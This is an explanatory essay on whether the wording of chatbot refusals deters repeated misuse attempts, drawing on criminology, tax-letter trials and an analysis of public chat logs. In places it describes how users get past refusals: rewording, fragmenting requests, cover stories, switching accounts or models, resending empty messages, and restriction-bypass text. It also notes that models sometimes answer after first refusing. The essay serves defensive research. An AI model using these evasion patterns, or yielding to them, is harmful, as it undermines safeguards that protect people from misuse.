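# Can the wording of AI refusals deter repeated misuse attempts?

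## Refusals, deterrence and the decision to try again

A refusal is a reply in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train the underlying large language models (programs that generate text in response to a prompt) to refuse when an answer could help someone do harm, for example by writing a phishing email or planning a harassment campaign. Many studies examine whether models refuse the right requests, but far fewer examine what people do after reading a refusal. Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that refusal benchmarks measure what a model does with a prompt but not how the user responds.

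After an AI refuses a request, the person who made it can stop or try again, and researchers have hardly tested whether the wording of the refusal influences that choice. Criminologists have spent decades on the closely related question of whether warning signs, cameras and threats of punishment deter people, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

### Blocking and deterring

A refusal blocks a request if it gives the person nothing they can use. It may also deter the person, meaning that they refrain from further attempts because of the consequences they expect, above all the risk of detection and punishment. Anyone who reads the transcript can check whether a refusal blocked the request, but checking whether it deterred the person requires knowing what they did afterwards, often in places the AI company cannot see.

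A refusal can block a request without deterring the user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations, and OpenAI inferred from these reports that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The case came to light through the user's own editing requests, though, and a user who gave up after a refusal would have left no such record.

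After a refusal a person can:

- give up the harmful aim, perhaps taking a lawful substitute that the model offers;
- send the same request again, unchanged;
- reword it, cut it into harmless-looking pieces or add a cover story;
- open a new conversation or a new account;
- take the request to another AI system, including one that runs on the person's own computer with no company watching;
- fall back on older means, such as a search engine, a forum or an accomplice.

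Persistence means further attempts at the same misuse after a refusal, whether in the same conversation, a new one or a new account. Desistance means giving up the misuse. Someone who switches to a competitor's chatbot to continue has not desisted, although the first company's logs look the same either way. Organised groups already use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

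### Five ways to change the setting

Situational crime prevention tries to reduce offences by changing the immediate setting rather than the offender's character. It grew out of British government research in the 1960s and 1970s on the treatment of young offenders. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, recounts that whether a boy absconded from a training school seemed to depend more on how the school was run than on his personality or background. This research led to the idea of making specific crimes seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to potential offenders. Clarke gives the example of caller identification in New Jersey, which seems to have cut obscene phone calls substantially by threatening callers' anonymity. He notes that many people might have expected such measures to fail against a seemingly random sexual offence.

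A chat window is also a setting, and the company that runs it controls nearly everything in it. The standard list of situational crime prevention measures comes from Cornish and Clarke (2003), who expanded an earlier list of 16 techniques to 25, grouped under five aims, in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*. They were responding to the criminologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that a setting can create the wish to offend as well as the opportunity, and so they added the fifth aim, reducing provocations. In the table below, the examples of techniques come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and the sample sentences illustrate what a refusal could contain.

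| Aim | Existing technique | Sample sentence for a refusal | What gives the sentence its force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering column locks | "Rewording this request will not change the answer." | The model refusing the reworded request as well |
| Increase the risks | Red light cameras | "The company logs requests like this and may review your account." | The reader's belief that someone is checking |
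| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags on merchandise | "I have left out the details that would make this usable." | The absence of those details |
| Reduce provocations | Polite service | "I can't help with this, though you may have a good reason for asking." | The wording |
| Remove excuses | "Shoplifting is stealing" | "Opening someone else's account without permission is a crime." | The wording |

Wording cannot increase the effort that misuse takes or reduce its rewards. A steering lock works without a warning label, which on its own would deter people only until someone turned the wheel. If a refusal says that rewording won't help and the model then gives way to the second phrasing, the person learns that the statement was false. Wording can help raise the perceived risk, but monitoring and enforcement have to sustain that belief among people who test it or compare notes.

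Written warnings have been used before to try to prevent computer intrusion. NSCR's *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from a Dutch crime research institute, describes experiments in which criminologists showed short banners to intruders on decoy computers. The banners carried messages such as "you are being watched", which raises perceived risk, or "this is illegal", which removes an excuse.

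Today's refusals lean towards removing excuses. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and found the refusals mostly explicit and strongly moral, softened mainly by offers of safer alternatives. Their categories match the techniques for removing excuses fairly well. A refusal that cites the company's policy sets a rule, and one that calls the request wrong appeals to conscience. One that supplies a lawful alternative resembles what Cornish and Clarke call assisting compliance, the technique behind litter bins and public lavatories. The scheme has no category for statements that the user is being monitored, either because they are rare in refusals or because the coders were not looking for them.

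The effect of an appeal to conscience depends on who reads it. Cornish and Clarke distinguish three types of offender. Predatory offenders arrive ready to offend and weigh only risk, effort and reward. Provoked offenders react to pressures or irritations in the setting. Mundane offenders are basically law-abiding and need an excuse for offences such as pilfering at work or driving home drunk. Cornish and Clarke expect the removal of excuses to work mainly on mundane offenders and beginners, and doubt that it moves predatory offenders at all. The types are deliberately crude and the argument is theoretical, but AI users of the predatory type are easy to find. In OpenAI's 2026 account of a scam network in Cambodia, workers in a few cases identified themselves to ChatGPT as scammers, for instance by giving "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice, so they probably did not need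 reminding that fraud is wrong.

Cornish and Clarke add that one cue can carry several meanings, which complicates any experiment on wording. "This is illegal" may appeal to one reader's conscience and lead another to suspect that somebody has noticed. If the sentence reduces retries, researchers cannot tell from that result alone which of the two effects was responsible.

### When another attempt is worth it

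The decision to retry fits into one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, *V* the value of success to the person, *c* the effort of trying, *q* the chance of punishment as the person perceives it, and *S* the severity of that punishment, with *V*, *c* and *S* in the same units. The person retries when

*pV* > *c* + *qS*.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected cost. This simplifies the economic theory of crime in Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, where a person offends if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. The simplified version sets the value of those other activities at zero and allows punishment to follow an attempt whether or not it succeeds.

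If *V* = 100, *p* = 0.10, *c* = 2, *q* = 0.01 and *S* = 500, the expected gain is 10, while effort and expected punishment total 2 + 5 = 7, so the person tries again. If the person comes to think punishment is twice as likely, *q* rises to 0.02, the total rises to 12 and the person stops. Halving *p* to 0.05 also stops them, because the gain falls to 5 while the total stays at 7. With the other values unchanged, the person stops once *q* rises above 0.016 or *p* falls below 0.07. Someone with no fear of punishment would keep trying until *p* fell below 0.02, when the effort alone would exceed the gain.

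The wording of a refusal and the model's behaviour affect different terms of this sum. As a threat, the wording changes only what the person believes about *q* and *S*. Wording that makes the person feel guilty or annoyed may also change *c* or *V*. The model's behaviour sets *p*. A refusal can include the claim that further attempts are pointless, but the person can test that in seconds by trying again. A claim about monitoring is much harder to test, so it stays credible for longer, whether or not it is true.

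One refusal also doesn't bring *p* down to zero. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so identical requests can draw different replies. In chat logs of Vicuna-13b, an early open chatbot, Kireyev found two users who had sent the same request for a violent gangster's speech. One got a refusal and the other got the speech. Models differ a great deal in how consistently they refuse. Llama-2-13b-chat, an older model from Meta, refused 68% of the risky prompts in the same kind of data, and for nearly half of them Kireyev estimated the chance of refusal at above 90%. When refusal is that likely, a person has less reason to resend the prompt, however politely or sternly the model phrases its answer. The rule also covers a single attempt, and the chance of at least one success grows with every further try.

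The example makes *S* large, as if the person feared a police report, but for many users the likely penalty is losing a free account. If *S* were 10 and everything else stayed the same, the person would stop only if they believed the chance of punishment was at least 80%. It is hard to see how any sentence in a refusal could convince them of that.

Doubling *S* to 1,000 raises the cost to 12, just as doubling *q* does. A 1% chance of losing 500 and a 50% chance of losing 10 count equally under the rule, so it gives no reason to stress the likelihood of punishment over its size. Any reason to prioritize perceived certainty, meaning a person's own estimate of how likely detection and punishment are, has to come from evidence. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, names it as the most important factor in a large body of research. In Becker's theory, probability matters more than the size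 of the punishment only if offenders like risk. Equal percentage changes in the two have equal effects on people who are indifferent to risk, and size matters more for people who dislike it.

The rule has no separate term for conscience or annoyance. Clarke's account of the offender does include moral costs, and one could add them to *c*, but a number for guilt would be even more of a guess than the others. The rule is most useful for the calculating user, and it probably poorly describes someone who types an ugly request on impulse.

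### Partial effects and side effects

Restrictive deterrence occurs when people offend less, for a shorter time or more carefully because of the risk, but don't stop. Guan and Lo (2021), in *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, trace the idea to the criminologist Jack Gibbs, who meant a lower frequency of offending, and to Bruce Jacobs, who added the skills offenders use to avoid detection. A chatbot user who believes that chats are monitored might send fewer harmful requests, but another might send just as many in blander words, in which case the warning has made misuse harder for the company to detect.

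Displacement occurs when a blocked or deterred offence moves to another place, time, method or tool. Suppose the person in the example knows of a second chatbot with a lower chance of success, 0.06, and a higher effort, 4, but no perceived risk. Its net value is 6 − 4 = 2, against 3 for the first service, so the person stays with the first. If a warning doubles *q* on the first service, a further attempt there is worth −2, and the person moves to the second. Clarke reports that research on situational measures has generally found fairly little displacement, partly because people who will commit one offence often balk at committing another. That finding rests on crimes in physical places, where moving takes time and local knowledge. Changing chatbots takes very little effort, and the person would be attempting the same offence.

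Reactance is the urge to do something because someone has said not to. Cornish and Clarke come close to describing it when they warn that petty, dictatorial or plainly unenforceable rules may challenge even ordinary people. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily moral refusals leave some users feeling shamed or provoked, though they studied the models' replies, not the users' reactions. In the decision rule, reactance raises *V* because getting past the refusal becomes rewarding in itself. If *V* rises from 100 to 130, the expected gain is 13, which still exceeds the cost of 12 after the warning, so the person retries.

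A chilling effect arises when legitimate users avoid lawful requests because they fear surveillance, judgement or punishment. Clarke records an old objection of the same kind, that situational prevention "punishes" the law-abiding by infringing their freedom and privacy. A simple example gives the objection some support. A nurse wants to know at what dose a common drug becomes dangerous. She values the answer at 6, expects to get it and has to spend an effort of 2, so she asks. If a monitoring notice then persuades her that there is a 1% chance of a mistaken punishment of severity 500, the expected punishment is 5. Together with her effort that makes 7, which is more than the answer is worth to her, so she doesn't ask. The misuser in the first example, who has the same beliefs about punishment but far more to gain, tries again.

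## Does the chance of being caught deter more than the size of the penalty?

Most reviewers of deterrence research conclude that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. The decision rule does not predict this. The criminologist Daniel Nagin made the case in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a short summary for policymakers that the US National Institute of Justice based on Nagin's review, lists as its first point that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

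### Evidence from police and prisons

The evidence on certainty comes mainly from changes in policing. In a later review, *Deterrence*, Nagin puts most trust in sudden changes unrelated to the crime rate. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while crimes like fraud, which depend less on visible police, changed less. In a later randomised experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

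Harsher sentences have a weaker record of deterring crime. Offenders in Florida face adult courts and much heavier penalties from the age of 18, but two economists found almost no drop in offending at that age. Another researcher found that young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when the law began treating them as adults, but she found no convincing sign that they offended less. The best evidence that harsher sentences do deter comes from California, where a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one.

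These studies compare changes that aren't equivalent. Doubling the patrols on a street corner changes an offender's surroundings immediately, while adding five years to a twenty-year sentence affects only the distant future. Nagin's own explanation is that the first weeks in jail deter and the later years add little. He cites a trial in which the threat of even a short spell in jail got people to pay overdue fines. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin takes the name as a reminder that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. The evidence supports likely, moderate penalties over unlikely, severe ones, but only if people mind the penalty.

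Nagin has also narrowed the claim to the chance of apprehension, which is the subject of nearly all the evidence. He finds little evidence on whether a more certain prison term after arrest deters anyone. He thinks police prevent crime mostly as "sentinels", whose presence makes an opportunity look too risky to take. An officer on the corner can also step in and stop the crime, so these studies cannot fully separate fear of punishment from the expectation of failure. Like the officer, a chatbot that refuses every version of a request can stop the act itself, however it words the refusals.

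Reviewers disagree more about how strong deterrence is than about which aspect of punishment matters most. Durlauf and Nagin call the evidence for substantial deterrent effects overwhelming. Chalfin and McCrary (*Criminal Deterrence*, 2017) call it mixed, though they too find far more evidence that crime responds to police than to the severity of sanctions. Tyler ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity third. Nagin is more doubtful about speed, partly because few researchers have measured it and partly because people may prefer to get an unpleasant punishment over with.

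### Attitudes to risk

Becker's theory can explain the greater effect of certainty only if offenders like risk. A 20% chance of a fine of 100 and a 10% chance of a fine of 200 both cost 20 on average, but people who dislike risk should fear the second more, because it exposes them to a larger loss.

The same point follows from a short derivation. Let *Y* be what the offender has if nobody catches them, *f* the fine, *q* the chance of paying it and *U*(*x*) the satisfaction they get from having *x*. Their expected satisfaction is

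(1 − *q*)*U*(*Y*) + *qU*(*Y* − *f*).

Raising *q* by 1% lowers this by 1% of *q*[*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *f*)]. Raising *f* by 1% lowers it by about 1% of *qfU*′(*Y* − *f*), where *U*′ is the satisfaction from one more unit of money. The change in *q* therefore hurts more only if

[*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *f*)] / *f* > *U*′(*Y* − *f*).

The left side is the average value of each unit of money the fine takes away, and the right side is the value of a unit to someone who has already paid the fine. The left side is larger only if money is, on average, worth more to people when they have more of it. Economists call such people risk-lovers.

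Offenders may well like risk, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The derivation assumes that the official penalty is the only consequence of getting caught. Nagin points out that an arrest can bring censure from family and friends and the loss of a job, whatever sentence follows. These informal consequences barely change with the length of the sentence, so a cautious person could greatly fear arrest but care little whether the sentence is five years or ten. People may also care less about years in prison far in the future. For AI misuse, whether informal consequences deter people matters more than whether offenders like risk, because an anonymous user may not face those consequences.

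### How people learn the risk

Few people know the true chance of getting caught, so they estimate it from experience. Anwar and Loughran studied how serious adolescent offenders in the United States revised their estimates over time. They reported in 2011 that being arrested after a single crime raised an offender's estimated risk by 6.3%. *On Deterrence*, by Schubert and Mulvey, cites this work and gives the average increase after an arrest as about 5%. When an offence went undetected, the estimate fell.

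This makes it harder to interpret surveys in which people who think punishment is likely also report less offending. Some of them may offend less because they fear punishment, but others may think punishment is likely only because they have never offended and got away with it.

According to Reclaiming Futures' *Deterrence*, a summary of the same research from a US youth justice programme, offenders with a long record became so sure of their odds of being caught that new experiences stopped changing their estimates. An arrest for violent crime also didn't change offenders' beliefs about the risk of money-making crime, or vice versa. If AI users learn in the same way, suspending an account over a phishing email may do little to change its owner's view of the risk of asking for help with harassment.

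A simple rule for updating beliefs, much simpler than Anwar and Loughran's model, shows why long experience matters. Suppose someone puts the chance of punishment at *q* and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on *n* past attempts. After *m* further attempts without punishment, the estimate becomes

*q* × *n* / (*n* + *m*).

Suppose a warning has persuaded two chatbot users that the chance of being punished is 2%. The misuser in the earlier example would try again if it fell below 1.6%. A newcomer who gives the 2% estimate the weight of 5 attempts would lower it to about 1.4% after two unpunished attempts. An experienced user who gives it the weight of 50 attempts would need thirteen to get below 1.6%. Reports of other users' unpunished attempts can also lower the estimate. One real punishment raises the estimate by much more than an unpunished attempt lowers it, to about 18% for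 the newcomer and about 4% for the experienced user.

A newcomer faces ambiguity, which means they don't know the odds of being caught. The warning "We may review your account" is ambiguous because "may" could mean one case in ten or one in a million. Ambiguity can make a first warning more frightening to a nervous reader, who might assume the worst, but a sceptical reader might assume it is a bluff. It also gives the reader little evidence for believing they will be caught, so a few attempts without consequences can overturn that belief.

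Lawrence Sherman described a similar decline in a 1990 review of police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in patrols or arrests. Crime usually fell at first, but the effect often began to fade after a short time, sometimes while the extra police were still there. In some places the effect outlasted the crackdown, probably because offenders took a while to notice that the extra police had gone. Sherman suggested short crackdowns that move from target to target, so offenders keep overestimating the risk.

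This suggests that a standard warning at the end of every chatbot refusal is unlikely to deter much. A persistent user might read it twenty times in an evening without consequence, which is good evidence that the warning is routine. A company's warnings would probably be more credible if it gave them rarely and then visibly limited the account if the user carried on. Silent enforcement wouldn't deter much either, because a user who is banned weeks later without an explanation may not connect the ban with the request that caused it.

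### Letters to people who had not paid

Criminologists can rarely assign threats at random, but tax offices and fee collectors can, because they send thousands of letters and can vary a paragraph between recipients. Their trials are the clearest tests of whether a warning's wording changes behaviour.

For *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2009) worked with the agency that collects Austria's television and radio licence fee. In 2005 the fee was between €206 and €263 a year, and households could receive the programmes without paying it. The agency had a list of 50,498 people who appeared not to have registered. It sent no letter to 5% of them and randomly assigned each of the rest one of six versions of a letter.

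The plain letter said that the agency had no registration for the address and asked for a reply within 14 days. The threat letter added that an inspector would contact anyone who didn't respond, and that refusing to cooperate could lead to an official inquiry, legal consequences and considerable costs. The moral letter described non-payment as harmful to honest households and registration as a matter of fairness. The letter about other people's behaviour said, accurately, that 94% of households had registered. Two more letters each combined the threat with one of the other messages. Every envelope also held a sheet stating the maximum fine.

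The table gives the responses within 50 days as shares of the letters delivered.

| Letter | New registrations | Updates from households already paying |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.62% | 29.13% |
| Threat | 9.67% | 29.74% |
| Others' behaviour | 8.23% | 27.47% |
| Others' behaviour and threat | 9.70% | 27.84% |
| Moral appeal | 8.19% | 25.87% |
| Moral appeal and threat | 9.32% | 28.27% |

The threat raised new registrations by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points in all three comparisons, more than chance would easily explain. The moral appeal and the information about others had no measurable effect on registrations overall. In the published version, *Testing enforcement strategies in the field* (2013), the information had a weak positive effect in places where people believed evasion was common. That makes sense, since people there were more likely to have expected a figure below 94%.

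The largest effect came from sending any letter at all. Only 0.81% of people who weren't sent a letter registered within 50 days, compared with 7.67% of those who were, including those whose letters never arrived. Some of this difference reflects convenience, because the letter came with a form and a prepaid envelope. To test whether fear also played a part, Fellner and colleagues surveyed 3,233 students at the University of Innsbruck about an imagined household. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students put the risk of an inspection at about 38 if the household had received no letter. A letter added 23 points, and the threat added about 3 more. Neither changed the fine they expected. The threat seems to have worked by making detection look more likely, which fits the claim that the chance of being caught deters more than the size of the penalty. But its explicit wording raised the perceived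 risk far less than the letter itself, which showed that the agency had noticed the household.

The last column of the table shows a risk of using moral language. Among people who were already paying, the moral appeal lowered the reply rate by more than 3 percentage points. Fellner and colleagues suspect that reminding honest people about cheats made them less willing to cooperate. The threat on its own had no clear effect on this group, perhaps because they knew they had paid and so had little to fear.

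The agency also backed its letters with enforcement. In 2004 its inspectors had caught evaders in about a third of their door-to-door checks. The effect of the letters ended after 50 days, and Fellner and colleagues expect threats to work in the long run only if inspections continue.

A much larger body of trials suggests the same. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024), in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, pooled 270 estimates from 53 papers on messages to taxpayers. Their main figures come from the 44 papers that reported the compliance rate without any message, which averaged about 25%. A plain reminder raised this to 27.7%. A reminder with a moral appeal or another message without a threat raised it to 29.1%, and one that mentioned audits or fines raised it to 30.9%. They counted any message with a threat as deterrence, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the chance of an audit from the effect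 of the size of the fine.

The true effects are probably smaller. Antinyan and Asatryan found that the less precise estimates tended to be more positive, a sign that researchers leave disappointing trials unpublished. They also found that messages seemed to have less effect after two months, but this result became too weak to rely on once they accounted for other differences between the trials.

### A threat that misfired

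In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to tell them that it would closely examine their next returns. It then began examining all of them. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), the department's own report, compared them with taxpayers who had received no letter. Among people with low and middle incomes, the letter raised state tax payments by an average of $87, or about 6%. The average increase was $186 for those with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax, and $36 for everyone else. People whose employers withhold their tax have less opportunity to cheat, so they had less to correct.

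High earners, however, declared a tax liability that fell sharply compared with the control group's, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod report in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (2001). In an earlier paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), they suggested that such taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, which would give them a reason to declare a low income as an opening offer.

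Coleman's account is milder. State tax among high earners fell by an average of $288, but the margin of error was in the thousands because a few people's incomes had changed sharply. A test that ignores extreme values still showed a negative effect, so the letter probably did backfire for some high earners, though these data can't establish by how much in dollars. Their response is still a useful caution for AI companies, whose most skilled misusers may also respond to a warning by preparing a better approach.

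The Minnesota trial also tested two letters without threats, each sent to about 20,000 ordinary taxpayers. One explained that taxes pay for schools, health care and other services, and had no clear effect. The other corrected the belief that most people cheat, and modestly raised reported income and tax. A similar message in Austria failed overall, but it went to suspected evaders rather than taxpayers in general. Coleman adds that some recipients may have read even the friendly letters as a hint of an audit.

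### Anonymous users

Austrian licence-fee letters were addressed to recipients by name at their homes, which was enough to show that the sender knew whom to pursue. A warning in a chat window shows that a system has recognised the request as harmful, but not that anyone knows who made it.

Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a product of several chances, and the same applies to a chatbot. If the company's system flags 90% of harmful requests, someone acts on 10% of the flags, the company can trace the account to a real person in 20% of those cases, and half of those people receive a penalty they mind, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9%. Flagging every request would raise it only to 1%, while doubling the share of traceable accounts would raise it to 1.8%. From a refusal, the user can infer that the first number is high but can only guess at the others. Warnings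 to people searching for child abuse material have the same problem when the searcher doubts that anyone can trace them.

Anonymity also removes the social consequences that may explain why the certainty of being caught matters so much in ordinary crime. A user who loses a free account under an invented name doesn't have to explain it to a spouse or an employer. Someone who logs in through their workplace or pays with their own bank card has more to lose and is more like the taxpayers in these trials, so the results should apply better to them than to someone with a disposable account.

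Fellner and colleagues also point out that the offence in their television-fee trial could not move elsewhere, because they measured whether evaders started to pay. AI companies lack this advantage, since a chatbot user who believes the warning can take the request to another service.

A threat is also less believable when it goes to more people. Minnesota could examine 1,724 returns, but about 1.85 million taxpayers met the basic conditions for the trial, and few of them would have believed a promise to examine every return. A company that puts the same warning in millions of refusals is asking its users to believe a similar promise.

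## What people do after a chatbot refuses them

The most direct evidence on how people respond to AI refusals comes from chat logs, which show whether a person wrote again after being refused. Kireyev analysed 354,127 conversations with 15 models from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large published collections of chats that users agreed to share. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demonstration site where visitors tried different chatbots between April and August 2023. WildChat comes from a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Kireyev used its conversations from April 2023 to July 2025.

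Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sampled thousands of replies and found that about 2.5% were refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. Kireyev's figures for ordinary traffic are higher, between 2% and 22% depending on the model, perhaps because they include replies in which the model said it lacked the ability to help.

### Using chance as an experiment

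Simply comparing people who got a refusal with people who got an answer would be misleading. Models mostly refuse riskier requests, and people who send those tend to leave early whatever the reply. An AI company could solve this by refusing at random, but it would then have to answer some requests it considers dangerous. Kireyev instead relies on the randomness already present in chatbots' replies. The method has four steps:

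1. An AI classifier labels the model's first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not.
2. A moderation tool scores the user's first prompt for risk, and Kireyev drops the prompts that score close to zero.
3. Another program turns each remaining prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that prompts with similar content get similar numbers.
4. Kireyev compares refused and answered prompts with similar content and risk, and checks whether the user wrote again after the first reply.

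Kireyev uses "re-engagement" to mean that the user sends another message after their first prompt and the model's reply. This third message in the conversation counts even if it is empty.

A request for the synopsis of a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another appears word for word in ten conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once, a difference that the content of the request cannot explain.

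Exact duplicates like these are too rare to support the whole study, so the main estimate also uses predictions. Let *Y* be 1 if the user writes again and 0 if not. Let *m* be the predicted chance that the user would write again after an answer, and *e* the predicted chance that the chatbot refuses the prompt. If *R* is the number of refused conversations, the estimated effect of a refusal is

(1/*R*) × {sum over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered conversations of [*e*/(1 − *e*)] × (*Y* − *m*)}.

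The first sum compares what people did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects the predictions using people who did get an answer, with the most weight on prompts the chatbot usually refuses. One of the nine refused cartoon conversations contributes −0.29, because *m* was 0.29 and the user didn't write again. The user who got the synopsis also left, although *m* was 0.37. This suggests the predictions are too high for this prompt, so the correction adds back about 0.37. Over all the risky prompts sent to this version of GPT-4 Turbo, the result is −13.4 percentage points.

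The results show the effect of a refusal only if, among prompts with the same content and risk score, nothing else affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user writes again. This assumption is plausible for exact duplicates but less certain for prompts that are only similar. A prompt might contain signs that its writer wants to get round the model's restrictions, and the 1,024 numbers might not capture them. If the chatbot refused such prompts more often and their writers were unusually likely to try again, the study would underestimate how many people a refusal deters. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 groups with precise estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

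### How many people write again

Kireyev analysed each model separately on each set of conversations. This gave 19 groups, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. The table shows how much a refusal changed the chance that the user wrote again. "Risky" means prompts that Kireyev selected for their raised risk scores, and "general" means a sample of ordinary traffic.

| Model and source | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
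|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
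| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without safety training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 groups, a refusal made people less likely to write again, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for content changed the estimates a great deal in some groups. For Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, it reduced the gap between refused and answered users from 21 percentage points to 3.

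The size of the effect depends on the users as well as the model. A refusal from the same version of GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points among the risky prompts. Some of the smaller effects also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Kireyev labeled refusals with a different classifier, the effect for Vicuna-13b shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

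Models that refuse very consistently are hard to study this way. The table omits Llama-2-13b-chat, Meta's strict older model, because it answered too few comparable prompts for a precise estimate. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the models whose refusals should discourage users most.

Kireyev's figures for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo imply that users wrote again after about 14% of refusals, and would have done so about 27% of the time if the model had answered the same prompts. A refusal roughly halved re-engagement, but most of these conversations would have ended after one reply anyway.

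Even this halving doesn't show that refusals deter misuse. People who write again after an answer may want a longer version or a correction, while those who write again after a refusal are usually still trying to get the first answer. Researchers would have to compare two kinds of refusal to find out whether one deters retries better than the other, but this study compares refusing with answering.

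### What people write after a refusal

Kireyev used an AI model to classify the user's next message in 3,046 conversations where the user wrote again after a refusal, and in 2,000 where the user wrote again after an answer. Some users had several of these conversations. The table leaves out empty messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
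| Escalates, for example with threats or manipulation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without trying again | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, closing remarks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The first row mostly reflects ordinary refinement when it follows an answer, so the escalation and complaint rows are better signs of how a refusal changes the conversation. Escalation was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints were eight times as common.

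Together, retries and escalation made up 78% of the messages after a refusal. Users wrote again after about 14% of GPT-4 Turbo's refusals, so if the 78% average also held for that model, about one refusal in nine led to another visible attempt in the same conversation. About one in ten messages after a refusal started a new topic, though it isn't clear from the logs whether the user had given up the first request or put it aside.

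The GPT-3.5 Turbo group was unusual because its estimate was positive, meaning that people may have been more likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. In this group, 41% of the follow-ups to refusals were empty messages, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. An empty message prompted a fresh reply, which often contained what the model had just refused to provide. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the effect fell from 7.0 points in the matched data to 1.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra follow-ups seem to come from persistent users who had learned that the model would often answer after first refusing.

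### Short and long refusals

Kireyev makes one comparison relevant to wording, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Refusals shorter than that model's median of 349 characters reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points, and longer ones reduced it by 9.6 points. This could be read as evidence that short refusals deter people better.

The data are too imprecise to show whether short and long refusals differ in effect. The 95% interval runs from −25.2 to −8.0 for short refusals and from −14.6 to −4.5 for long ones, so they overlap widely. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for their difference would run from about 3 points in favour of long refusals to 17 in favour of short ones. This is only a rough guide because the estimates share a comparison group and many users.

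The model also determined the length of each refusal. It may have given short refusals to blatant requests and longer ones to borderline requests, whose writers had more reason to continue. Long refusals may also have offered partial help or an alternative, giving the user something to reply to. A researcher would have to randomly assign different refusals to the same request to separate the effect of wording from these other causes.

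The pattern was reversed for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Short refusals (fewer than 62 characters in that group) were associated with a 14.3-point rise in re-engagement, and long ones with almost no change. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, but they don't support a general rule that short refusals make people leave. Experiments in which participants rate different refusal styles can randomise the wording, but they mostly measure opinions, not whether people retry.

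### Leaving a conversation and giving up

Even when a refusal clearly makes people leave a conversation, they may not have given up. Someone who closes the chat, opens a new one and sends the same prompt again has persisted in the sense used here, but counts in Kireyev's data as having left.

Kireyev's own examples include such users. One asked GPT-4 Turbo twice in the same month whether it would create a detailed game about the Second World War. The model refused in one conversation and answered in the other, and the user continued only the one where it answered. The same thing happened with another user, who twice sent GPT-3.5 Turbo the same text designed to get it to ignore its restrictions.

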